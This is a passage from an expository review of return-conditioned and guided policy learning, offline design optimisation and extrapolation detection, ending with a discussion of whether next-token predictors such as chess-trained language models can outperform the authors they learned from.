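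Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer stayed reliable because it could disregard the target. It receives the target and the situation as separate items in a sequence, and its attention layers can give an unfamiliar item little weight. To test this, they merged each target with its situation into a single item. The modified transformer followed the target much more closely, but its performance fell quickly once the target left the range of the data. The original model therefore seems to stay reliable by ignoring extreme targets rather than by reaching them.

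Subtracting earned reward from the target can also make an excessive request worse as an attempt goes on. If the target is 200 over 100 steps but the policy can earn only 1 per step, the request starts at 2 per step. It rises to 3 per step halfway through, when 150 remains over 50 steps, and to 11 per step with ten steps left, which is far from anything in the data.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared four targets for RvS on the same robot: 0.8 and 1.0 times the best recorded return, and 1.0 and 2.0 times an expert's return. The best target was 0.8 times the best recorded return on the medium data, and 1.0 times on medium-replay and medium-expert. With the expert's return as the target, RvS scored 73.3 on the medium data, 54.0 on medium-replay and 102.2 on medium-expert. With the same target on HalfCheetah, another robot, RvS did much worse, scoring 16.2 on the medium data and −0.4 on medium-replay.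 Imitating the best tenth of those two HalfCheetah datasets gives scores of 42.5 and 40.6.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, tested RvS with three other targets. In the table below, a target of 0.7 lies 70 percent of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's, and each score is an average over five training runs.

| Robot and data | Target 0.7 | Target 0.9 | Target 1.1 |
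|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 85.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 52.5 | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.9 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 41.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

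Each target is the best on three of the nine datasets. The highest target does best on the three datasets that include expert play, where it is close to what the experts achieved, and worst on the other six. These results are averages over training runs, which sometimes differed widely. On Hopper's medium-replay data with a target of 0.9, the standard deviation was 29 points.

### Settling for the best recorded behaviour

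Nguyen and colleagues propose two changes to training that make high targets safer. Showing the network high-return attempts more often lowered RvS's average score over the nine datasets from 64.6 to 61.7 when used alone. Adding a conservative penalty instead raised the average from 64.6 to 73.1, and using both changes raised it to 76.5. All of these scores used the expert's return as the target.

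The penalty applies to attempts in the top 5 percent of the data. During training, the program adds a random amount ε to the target of such an attempt, large enough to lift it to the highest recorded return or beyond. It then computes

penalty = ‖recorded action − π(situation, raised target)‖²

The network thus learns to produce the actions from one of the best recorded attempts when asked for a higher return than any in the data. In the essay example, this would be like copying the essays that earned a 9 and relabelling the copies 10, 11 and 12. Someone who then requested a 12 would get an essay worth about a 9 instead of gibberish. The relabelled copies contain no information about what a better essay would look like.

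The HalfCheetah scores fit this account. With both changes, RvS rose from −0.4 to 40.4 on the medium-replay data and from 16.2 to 42.2 on the medium data, almost matching the 40.6 and 42.5 from imitating the best tenth of attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues also applied the penalty to average or poor attempts, performance on Walker2d's medium-replay data fell, because the network learned to take mediocre actions when asked for high returns.

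A simpler safeguard would be to cap targets at the recorded maximum. Nguyen and colleagues object that this rules out extrapolation, whereas their penalty is only weighed against the ordinary training loss, which may still favour extrapolation. They report that their method scored far above the best recorded returns on Qbert and Seaquest. But they used the same targets as Chen and colleagues, so the same doubt about scales applies. On Seaquest, their method also scored lower than plain copying. They leave open whether strong generalisation beyond an offline dataset is possible.

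### A guarantee that depends on coverage

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. The bound assumes unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly. A task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and f(s) is the target in situation s. The theorem has three conditions:

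- **Coverage.** From every starting situation, the behaviour policy earns exactly the target return with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the probability that the reward or the next situation departs from a fixed rule is at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by the reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s′), where s′ is the next situation.

Under these conditions,

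average target − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a ten-step task with ε equal to one in 10,000, the bound is 0.12 for a target that the behaviour policy reaches one time in ten, so the return-conditioned policy gets very close to the target. If the behaviour policy reaches the target only one time in a thousand, the bound is 10.02, which rules nothing out because the return in this task cannot exceed 10.

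As α approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. If the requested return has zero probability under the behaviour policy, no positive α satisfies the coverage condition, so the theorem doesn't apply. The formula for the policy then gives zero divided by zero, as with the unseen grade of 10. This happens even in a deterministic environment, where ε is zero and selection for luck cannot occur.

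If ε is zero and α is positive, a policy whose target is the best possible return is optimal. However, α is positive only if the behaviour policy sometimes earned that return.

Because real datasets are finite, rare returns are a problem even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the additional error by a quantity that is proportional to 1/α and shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data. If nothing else changes, a return that is ten times rarer needs 10,000 times as much data for the same guarantee. The true requirement may be lower, since they don't know whether the fourth root is necessary.

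They also construct a deterministic task in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. A player first chooses between two roads. On the good road, each correct step earns 1, but the recorded player gets a step right one time in ten. On the poor road, a correct step earns 0.5, and the recorded player gets it right half the time. After a wrong step on either road, the player earns nothing more.

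To earn a return of 3, the player needs three correct steps in a row on the good road, which happens about once in 1,000 tries, or six in a row on the poor road, which happens about once in 64. Conditioning on a return of 3 therefore favours the poor road. Conditioning favours the good road only when the target return is higher than the poor road can produce. With 20 steps, such a return requires more than ten correct steps in a row on the good road, which happens less than once in 10 billion tries.

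Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this problem. They estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation. They can therefore learn from single steps which road is better, even if the data contain no complete successful trip.

A neural network might generalise where this kind of counting fails, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested RvS and the decision transformer on 100 random walks across a plane. A walk earned points for time in a goal region but lost points for time in a larger ring around it, so a walk that reached the goal usually lost more than it gained. Neither method learned to achieve a positive return. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, because even a poor walk's return then reflected how close it had got to the goal.

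### Joining halves of different attempts

Return-conditioned policies can also fail when every step of a good attempt appears in the data but no single recorded attempt contains them all. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the ability to combine such pieces trajectory stitching, and they give an example in which the failure does not depend on chance or limited data. Some recorded attempts begin at home, and none of these earns anything. Half of them go to a junction, where they always turn the wrong way. Other attempts begin elsewhere, pass through the same junction, turn the right way and earn 1.

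The best plan from home is to go to the junction and turn the right way. But the policy is undefined at home for a target return of 1, because no attempt from home in the training data earned 1. If the user requests 0, the policy goes to the junction half the time. The target there is still 0, so the policy takes the wrong turn.

In this example, changing the target to 1 at the junction would help a policy whose only inputs are the current situation and the target. It would not help a decision transformer, because the transformer's input also includes the earlier steps, and every recorded attempt that reached the junction from home turned the wrong way.

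In a simulated version, some recorded walks went up from the start and stopped short of the goal, while others went from the left side to the goal. RvS combined them almost as well as the dynamic programming methods, but the decision transformer failed completely. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added walks that went right from the start, RvS failed too. They conclude that in the easier case RvS had followed the usual behaviour, which happened to lead to a place from which other walks reached the goal, and that the high target had not guided it.

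Dynamic programming did much better than return conditioning on D4RL's ant mazes, where success depends on combining pieces of many aimless attempts. Return conditioning did better than a simple dynamic programming method on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but imperfect. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, dynamic programming's performance recovered.

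### Choosing a new target at every step

Liu and colleagues address the junction problem by dropping the consistency condition. Their method, R²CSL, conditions on the highest return-to-go recorded for the current situation and step. At the junction that value is 1, so the policy takes the correct turn, even though the target at home was 0.

They prove that this policy does at least as well, on average, as one that follows any consistent target from the data. The reason is easy to see in a deterministic environment, where an action that once led to the highest recorded return-to-go must lead to a state from which at least the rest of that return is achievable. If another attempt did better from there, the target rises, and it never has to fall by more than the reward received. This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. With the two bets from the previous section, the highest recorded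 return is 10, and conditioning on it selects the losing bet.

Setting a new target at each step doesn't fully solve the junction problem. At home, the highest recorded return-to-go is 0 in both directions, so the policy still reaches the junction only half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that an extended version, which looks several steps ahead when it sets the target, can find the best policy the data support.

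In a large task, the same situation almost never occurs twice, so there may be nothing to look up. In that case, R²CSL trains a second network to predict a high quantile of the return-to-go, for example the value that 99 percent of returns from similar situations fall below. In a small maze where 10 percent of the recorded attempts reached the goal, the method joined attempts successfully with the 95 percent quantile but not with the 85 percent quantile. When only 1 percent reached the goal, it needed the 99 percent quantile.

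On the nine robot datasets in the table, R²CSL averaged 66.9, compared with 58.2 for the best single fixed target. Much of this gain comes from avoiding bad targets, since picking the best of the three fixed targets separately for each dataset would give an average of 65.2. The remaining difference is due entirely to HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where R²CSL scored 38.7 and the best fixed target 15.2. In the medium-sized ant mazes, R²CSL scored no more than 0.5 out of 100, so a method proven able to join attempts may still fail to do so on a hard task. Adding learned action values to a transformer version raised its average on the robots from 76 to 85.

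Two papers also move away from hand-set target returns. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses learned action values to guide the target, and *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) replaces the return with a score for how much better an action is than average.

### Better actions than any on record

Even perfect joining only rearranges recorded actions. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, distinguish joining from finding a better action for a given situation than any in the data. They test the second ability on a task with a single situation and a reward of 1 − a², where the action a is a number. The best action is 0, but the data include only actions below −0.5 or above 0.5, so every recorded reward is less than 0.75.

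The decision transformer had little success at finding the missing actions, and predicting a better target for it didn't solve the problem. What worked was a critic, a separate network that learns to estimate the return that follows an action. Lin and colleagues start from the transformer's action and repeatedly move it in the direction in which the critic's estimate Q rises:

new action = old action + η × (slope of Q at the old action)

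The constant η sets the size of each move. If the critic has learned the reward exactly and η is 0.1, an initial action of 0.6 becomes 0.48 and then 0.384, and the reward rises from 0.64 to 0.77 and then 0.85. After a fixed number of moves, the method uses the action with the highest estimated reward.

Lin and colleagues added this correction to Reinformer, a variant of the decision transformer that predicts its own targets. Its average score over the nine robot datasets rose from 78.8 to 84.2, but its score in the largest of three mazes fell from 47.4 to 32.2. The correction relies on the critic being accurate about untried actions, and larger corrections usually made performance worse.

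The one-situation task is also a favourable case because the missing actions lie between recorded ones, so a smooth curve through the data passes close to the true values. If the data contained only actions above 0.5, the critic would have to extend the curve beyond the data, and many curves fit the same data. Following the slope could then lead to an action that the critic greatly overrates, which is again the problem of a faulty score.

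## Methods built to go past the best example

Conditioning on success often improves a policy only slightly. The player with two nearly equal slot machines, for example, chose the better one only 50.5 percent of the time after conditioning. An obvious next step is to exaggerate the change that conditioning makes. Image generators already do this with classifier-free guidance, which makes them follow prompts more closely.

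### Exaggerating the condition

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply guidance to policies. They train one network to imitate recorded actions, with a label that marks each action as good or not, and they hide the label in a tenth of the training examples. The network therefore learns both an ordinary policy, π(a | s), and a conditioned one, π(a | s, good). Guidance combines the two:

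guided probability ∝ π(a | s) × [π(a | s, good) / π(a | s)]^w

A weight w of 0 gives plain imitation and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. With the slot machines, a weight of 10 would make the player choose the better machine 55 percent of the time, and a weight of 100 would raise that to 88 percent.

If "good" means that the attempt succeeded, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the action's chance of success. Cubing it therefore has the same effect as keeping only actions that succeed in all three of three independent tries, which removes some of the luck. In Paster and colleagues' three-action gamble, a weight of 3 would cut the risky bet's share of the plays from a third to about a ninth and raise the average return from −0.17 to about 0.6. Guidance doesn't help with the request for a return of 10 in the two-bet example, because only the losing bet ever pays 10.

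In this formula, an action with probability zero stays at zero. A robot's actions are continuous, however, and a diffusion model produces them by starting from noise and repeatedly moving towards more probable values. It learns the slope of the log-probability, written ∇ log π, and guidance adds slopes:

guided slope = ∇ log π(a | s) + w × [∇ log π(a | s, good) − ∇ log π(a | s)]

Suppose the recorded steering angles follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the good ones have mean 1 and the same spread. With a guidance weight of w, the guided angles have mean w, so weights above 1 extrapolate beyond the average good angle. At a weight of 3, the mean is an angle that only about one recorded action in 700 exceeds, and at a weight of 10 the guided angles lie where there are no data. A weight of 3 helps if the best angle is 3 but overshoots if it is 1.5.

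Frans and colleagues prove that multiplying a policy's action probabilities by a non-negative function of the advantage never lowers the policy's average return, provided the function never falls as the advantage rises. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same situation. The result covers every guidance weight from 0 upwards, so the guided policy does at least as well as plain imitation. It doesn't follow that a weight of 3 beats a weight of 1 over a whole task. The proof also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, which no trained network provides.

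The theory does not fully explain the method's practical success. In some experiments, an action counted as good whenever its estimated advantage was at least zero, so its probability of being good was either 0 or 1. Raising either number to a power leaves it unchanged, so the weight should have made no difference, but Frans and colleagues found that changing the weight could still improve performance.

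Their clearest results come from simulated tasks in which the condition is a goal, such as a place in a maze, so there is no need to estimate advantages. They compared a weight of 3 with ordinary conditioning on 24 tasks. The success rate rose on 17, fell on 3 and did not change on 4. In the largest maze for a simple moving point, it rose from 4 to 30 percent. The biggest gain came when one network chose intermediate goals and another pursued them, with guidance applied to both. A simulated humanoid then reached its goal in a medium-sized maze 64 percent of the time, up from 23. But the same change reduced success in one of the point mazes from 75 to 57 percent, and no method ever solved the hardest puzzle. On some tasks, performance also fell when the weight was too high.

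These policies reached ordinary goals more reliably, but nobody conditioned them on an outcome better than any in their training data. Guidance also provides no sign of when it has extrapolated too far, so someone has to try the resulting actions to find out.

### Asking for better than usual, again and again

Trying the actions is central to a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Before each action, the model receives the phrase "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". During training, the phrase depends on how well the recorded action turned out, but in use it is always "Advantage: positive".

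To choose the phrase, a second network looks at the camera images and estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts count as very long ones. During fine-tuning on a particular task, the estimate of an action's advantage is

advantage = (steps remaining now − steps remaining 50 steps later) − 50

If the robot is estimated to have 300 steps left and, 50 steps later, 230 left, it has made 70 steps of progress in 50, an advantage of 20. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the data from the latest attempts counted as "positive". For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot had learned to fold reliably but slowly, they set it so that only about 10 percent did.

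The robot then attempts the task many times. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and on some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The corrections always count as positive. Amin and colleagues add everything to the data, retrain both networks from their original pre-trained versions, and can repeat the cycle.

Conditioning on "better than usual" avoids the problem with very high target returns, because the phrase describes many actions in any varied dataset. As the robot improves, its new attempts raise the standard for "usual", so the next round can target better actions while staying within the updated data.

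Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput (successful completions per hour). The new attempts more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding button-up shirts. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised throughput by 50 percent. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

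Part of the improvement came from new data. The model that made less than half as many espressos per hour already used the advantage phrases and had been trained on demonstrations of the task, but not on the new attempts and corrections. The labels mattered too. When Amin and colleagues used two established reinforcement learning methods to train policies on the same T-shirt data, neither policy was much better than the one from before the new attempts. They compared trained policies with each other and not with the people who had demonstrated the tasks, so the results don't show that the robot outperformed those people.

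The loop is limited because the robot discovers new behaviour mainly through human corrections and randomness in its own actions. If neither produces a better way to fold a shirt, there is no improvement to label as positive.

Guidance can strengthen the label's effect, and the model supports it because training hides the phrase 30 percent of the time. But high guidance weights pushed the robot towards the edges of its learned movements and made it overly aggressive. Amin and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the threshold and used weights between about 1.5 and 2.5 where guidance helped. *ReGuide* (2026) also combines guidance with repeated training. It trains a network on the policy's successes and failures to predict the effects of actions, uses that network to help guide new attempts, and then trains the policy on those attempts.

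### Asking for a better design than any on record

Testing new designs is often too expensive to do repeatedly. A chemist may have measured scores for thousands of molecules but only enough money to test a few hundred more, in a single round. Researchers call the task of proposing those candidates offline optimisation. One approach is to train a network to predict scores and search for the design with the highest predicted score, but the network may overrate that design. Another is to train a generative model on designs labelled with their scores, then request a score higher than any in the training data.

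A conditional diffusion model may or may not produce a better design when given a score higher than any in its training data. At each step, it receives a half-finished design and the requested score, and estimates what the finished design should look like. Suppose it is trained on model aeroplanes with scores up to 9, and longer wings always scored higher. The network may have learned to lengthen the wing in proportion to the score, so that a request for 10 gives a longer wing than any in the data, or it may have learned a curve that levels off at 9, which fits the data equally well. In the last steps, when little noise remains, the half-finished design is more informative about the result than the score is, so the network's estimate can depend little on the score and resemble the designs it was trained on. Even a longer wing may not earn a 10, because it could snap.

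Shrestha, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization*, tested requests for better-than-recorded outcomes on tasks with several competing objectives, such as cost and strength. Because no single design is best on such a task, the aim is to find a set of good trade-offs, called the Pareto front, in which no design can improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Their method trains a diffusion model with extra weight on the better designs. It then picks good recorded trade-offs, moves each one some distance beyond the data, adds a little random variation and asks the model for designs with the resulting objective values.

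The hypervolume of a set of designs is the volume of possible outcomes that at least one design in the set matches or beats on every objective. On an engineering task with five variables and three objectives, requesting the best recorded trade-offs gave a hypervolume of 9.32, and requesting better ones gave 10.11. For the controller of a simulated swimming robot, the better targets made no real difference, with 3.53 against 3.58. Across all the tasks, the full method had the best average rank of the methods compared, and it ranked well ahead of the best recorded designs on molecules and proteins.

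A larger hypervolume does not necessarily mean that a method has found a record-breaking design, because a set of designs can gain volume by filling gaps between known trade-offs as well as by moving past them. The method also proposes 256 designs, and the main comparison does not penalize the bad ones.

When Shrestha and colleagues moved the targets farther from the data, the gains were negligible, and the results for a simulated hopping robot varied much more between runs. They suspect that the model can't generalise so far from its training data. Performance also levelled off or fell slightly when they raised the guidance weight above 2.5. On the two robot tasks, no method they tested produced a set of controllers better than the best ones already in the data. Each controller for the hopping robot consists of about 10,000 numbers, and the model had only 4,500 controllers to learn from.

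### Where a model has to be accurate

More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner must know for offline optimisation to succeed. The usual standard in learning theory, probably approximately correct learning, requires a learner to predict well on typical cases, with high probability, from a reasonable number of samples. This standard is too weak for optimisation. For example, suppose a device with 40 switches scores 0.5 in every setting except one, which scores 1. A model that always predicts 0.5 is right about all but one of about a trillion settings, but it is useless for finding the best one.

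Qian and colleagues review proofs by Balkanski, Singer and others that are more troubling than this example, because they concern problems that are easy for anyone who can request new scores. One is to choose a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible, like placing radio masts to reach the most people. A simple procedure that keeps adding the mast that increases coverage most always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage, as long as it can look up the coverage of any arrangement. A learner can also accurately predict the coverage of typical arrangements from samples. Yet no method using only a reasonable number of samples can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best coverage.

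An offline learner can fail even on smooth, bowl-shaped functions. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a value within about 0.5 of the minimum from a reasonable number of samples. In all these constructions, the variables fall into hidden groups. A learner can infer enough about the groups from the samples to predict almost every score, but it can't infer the part that determines the best solution.

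These are worst cases, and a real chemistry dataset may be much easier. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several search procedures, including gradient descent on convex functions, it is enough for the model to be accurate at the points the procedure visits on its way to the answer. This requirement is much weaker, but the search still has to end at a point better than any in the data, and the model must be accurate there.

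One method links recorded designs into paths of gradual improvement, trains a diffusion model on whole paths and generates new ones. On five standard design tasks, its average rank was 3.1 among 25 methods. This is good evidence that learning how designs improve is more useful than learning scores one design at a time, though a method can rank high without improving much on the data.

### Structure in place of examples

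Without new measurements, a method needs an assumption to be accurate beyond its data. *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) makes its assumption explicit by fitting many smooth functions to the recorded scores, each with different settings for how quickly scores can vary. The program can find the low and high regions of each function without measuring any new designs. A generative model learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones across all the functions, and then starts from the best real designs. This works to the extent that the true scores behave like the fitted functions. Smooth functions fitted to the data won't reveal an abrupt failure, such as a wing that snaps at a length nobody has tried.

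A model can sometimes meet a request that goes beyond its training data because of how the request is structured. In *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider a request for a picture of a peacock eating ice cream when the training data include peacocks and include ice cream being eaten, but never both together. They assume that a picture's features determine which descriptions fit it. If "peacock" and "eating ice cream" depended on entirely separate features, the data would fully determine what the combined pictures look like, and a model could learn the parts separately and join them.

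Here the peacocks and the ice cream eaters share a feature, the beak. The combined distribution then depends on how common each kind of beak is among all pictures, including those missing from the data, so the data no longer determine that distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can still construct a valid picture if at least one kind of beak occurs in both groups. If the missing pictures are rare in the world as well as in the data, the combined distribution can also be approximated.

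They also show that, without further assumptions, a model cannot generate a picture to fit a description that never occurs in the data in any form. A grade of 10 is such a description if no essay in the data earned one. A model may still be able to write an essay that is both well argued and funny when no essay in the data was both, but only the teacher can decide whether that new combination deserves a 10.

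### Detecting a request outside the data

When a model fails to meet an unusual request, the failure usually isn't visible. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) explain why in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*. They study flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns velocities that carry random noise to finished samples along nearly straight paths. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, so a small change in the condition changes the velocities only a little. A condition just outside the training data therefore still produces a direct path and a plausible sample. Their experiments show the same for conditions far outside the data. They also cite FourCastNet, a weather model that researchers trained on data without severe tropical cyclones. When tested on the strongest kind, it forecast mild conditions.

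Diverging Flows trains the network on invalid conditions as well as valid ones. The program can find invalid conditions by slightly altering valid ones in whatever way most disturbs the flow. The network learns the usual direct paths for valid conditions, and paths that change speed and turn aside for invalid ones. After training, the program measures how far each path strays from a straight line between its start and end, and flags the request if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that only a fixed share of a separate set of valid conditions, such as 5 percent, raises a false alarm.

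The table gives the probability that a detector rates a random invalid condition as more suspicious than a random valid one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ensemble consists of three ordinary models, and their disagreement serves as the warning.

| Task | Invalid condition | Ordinary model | Ensemble | Diverging Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting movement along a spiral | A point off the spiral | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.998 |
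| Forecasting temperature | An impossible hot spot | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Redrawing handwritten digits as house numbers | A picture of clothing | 0.53 | not tested | 0.96 |
| Redrawing handwritten digits as house numbers | A Japanese character | 0.51 | not tested | 0.86 |

The ordinary model's paths were almost useless as a warning, and its estimate of its output's likelihood was no better. Diverging Flows added less than 1 percent to sampling time and hardly affected the quality of valid samples.

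Tsakonas and colleagues did not test requests for record scores, and their goal conflicts with that of offline design because they want the model to treat everything outside the data as an error, while a designer hopes that some of those requests will work. The engineering targets that Shrestha and colleagues set just beyond the record might have been flagged and still led to better designs. A designer would have to measure the results to learn whether the model met a request, since a detector can show only that the request lies outside the data.

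The methods that surpassed their training examples had additional help. The robots collected new data, and people judged their attempts. The design methods could rely on scores that changed smoothly or on familiar parts, and a final test separated the good candidates from the bad. A teacher who wants an essay worth a 10 could similarly ask the model for essays that are better than usual, grade them, and train the model again on the results. If the teacher asks for a 10 once and never grades the result, the model can rely only on the structure it learned from its training essays.

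## Whether a text predictor can write better than every author it has read

Some researchers hope that ordinary human writing contains enough structure for a model to write better than any of its authors. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, about the opposite view, that a model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, saying that one could ask a smart enough network, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" Even if no such person exists, he thought there was a good chance that the network could extrapolate how they would behave.

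When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. What people write follows from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network that predicts the writing well must have learned something about those causes. It could then guess what a person with different characteristics would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that a model that predicts text well has learned what makes some authors more capable than others. The second is that it represents ability separately enough from subject and style that a prompt can raise the ability without changing the other two. The third is that it can still portray an author accurately when the requested ability is higher than any real author's.

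Sutskever's wording covers an easy case and a hard one. The easy case is a person who combines characteristics that real people have separately, which is a new arrangement of familiar parts, like the peacock eating ice cream. The hard case is a person with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us", which is more like the grade of 10. Success in the hard case depends heavily on how well networks generalise. When Patel interviewed Sutskever again in November 2025, they discussed why humans generalise better than models do.

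### Predicting an author can be harder than being one

Predicting a text can require more ability than writing it did, as Yudkowsky (2023) explains in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. This answers a common objection to Sutskever's view, that predicting the training text can't require more than human ability because humans wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes. The person who made the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Factoring becomes far harder than multiplying as the primes get larger.

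Similar cases are common. Scientists write up their results after watching the experiment, but a model has to predict them from the description of the method. An author can spend a day on a paragraph, while the model gets a fixed and fairly small amount of computation for each token. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* adds the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Predicting the moves well takes superhuman chess skill, even if a person typed them in.

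Even small language models are better than people at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3, a large model from 2020. A model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored about the same as everyone else. The gap between people and models was much smaller for tokens that were whole words.

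In 2022, language models predicted text better than people did but were still worse at answering questions and writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a similar point about planning, and notes that the models may have predicted better partly because they stored more general knowledge than any person.

A model also won't necessarily surpass humans at a task just because the task allows it. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post point out that almost every task leaves room for superhuman performance, including computing the digits of pi. Training reduces a network's average error over all its text, and learning grammar reduces that error much more than learning to factor the occasional large number. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to think that a text predictor must stop at human ability, but it doesn't show how far a particular model will get.

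### Predicting the mistakes as well

Even if a model acquires more ability than the authors it learned from, a prompt still has to bring that ability out, and accurate prediction can work against this. If a pupil who always forgets to carry has written 27 + 15 = 32, the best prediction for the pupil's answer to 38 + 14 is 42, even if the model could easily work out that the correct answer is 52. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a character's errors without being prone to them. The comparison supports the idea that a model may be more capable than its output suggests, but it also means that a model asked to continue ordinary writing should produce ordinary mistakes.

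Chess provides an example of this hidden ability. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict the next character in records of human games. The network was not given the players' ratings, but a test using its internal activity correctly identified whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 about 90 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for an untrained network.

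Karvonen then averaged the network's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference to the network's activity should make it play as though the players were stronger. The table shows the resulting win rates against the weakest level of Stockfish, with draws counted as half a win.

| Start of the game | Skill direction subtracted | No change | Skill direction added |
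|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Random opening moves look like bad play, and Karvonen's test classified 99.4 percent of games that began with them as low-skill. The network apparently continued these games with bad moves. Adding the skill direction restored much of the lost ability, so the network had been capable of better play.

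This is good evidence that a model can learn ability as a direction and that moving along it can improve the output, but much weaker evidence that a model can surpass the best authors in its training data. In normal games the improvement was under 3 percentage points, and moving too far along the direction made the network produce illegal moves and random characters. Karvonen suggests there was little room to improve because the players in the data, with an average rating of 1690, were already better than the network. If so, the network could detect signs of strong play that it could not produce itself.

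Another chess model, Allie, builds the direction into its input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million human games, each preceded by the players' ratings. They represent a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors:

input = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 500 gives the "weak" vector, 3000 gives the "strong" one, and 1750 gives an even mixture. The formula also accepts a rating of 3500, which makes γ equal to −0.2 and puts the input beyond the strong vector on the line through the two. But the network may not respond usefully to such an input, and return-conditioned policies often failed to do so when their targets exceeded the data.

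Even within the range of ratings in its training data, Allie needed more than a high target rating to play at a high level. It matched opponents rated around 2500, roughly grandmaster level, much more closely when it searched through possible continuations before moving than when it chose moves directly from the network's predictions. The search used only what the network had learned from human games, so that data was enough for grandmaster strength once the program had time to calculate. Strong human players also think ahead, and naming one in a prompt doesn't supply that calculation.

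### Beating every teacher without extrapolating

A model can surpass every author in its training data without portraying a better one. In the *Transcendence* experiment, a model trained on games by chess players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an implicit majority vote among those players.

Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40 percent of the time, and otherwise each makes a different blunder. A model that imitates all three will play the best move 40 percent of the time and each blunder 20 percent of the time. If it always chooses its most probable move, it will play the best move every time.

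A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. In the usual form,

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 / temperature)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the best move in the example rises from 40 to 57 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every author is equally likely to respond to every position, a perfectly trained model can't surpass its best author at a temperature of 1. Its score is then the average of its authors' scores, which can't be higher than the best one.

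Voting helps only when the best answer gets the most votes. If all three players made the same blunder 60 percent of the time, a low temperature would make the model blunder every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature works for a single author who is usually right and otherwise errs at random. It also works for several authors who are each excellent on their own set of positions and random elsewhere, provided the test draws on more than one set.

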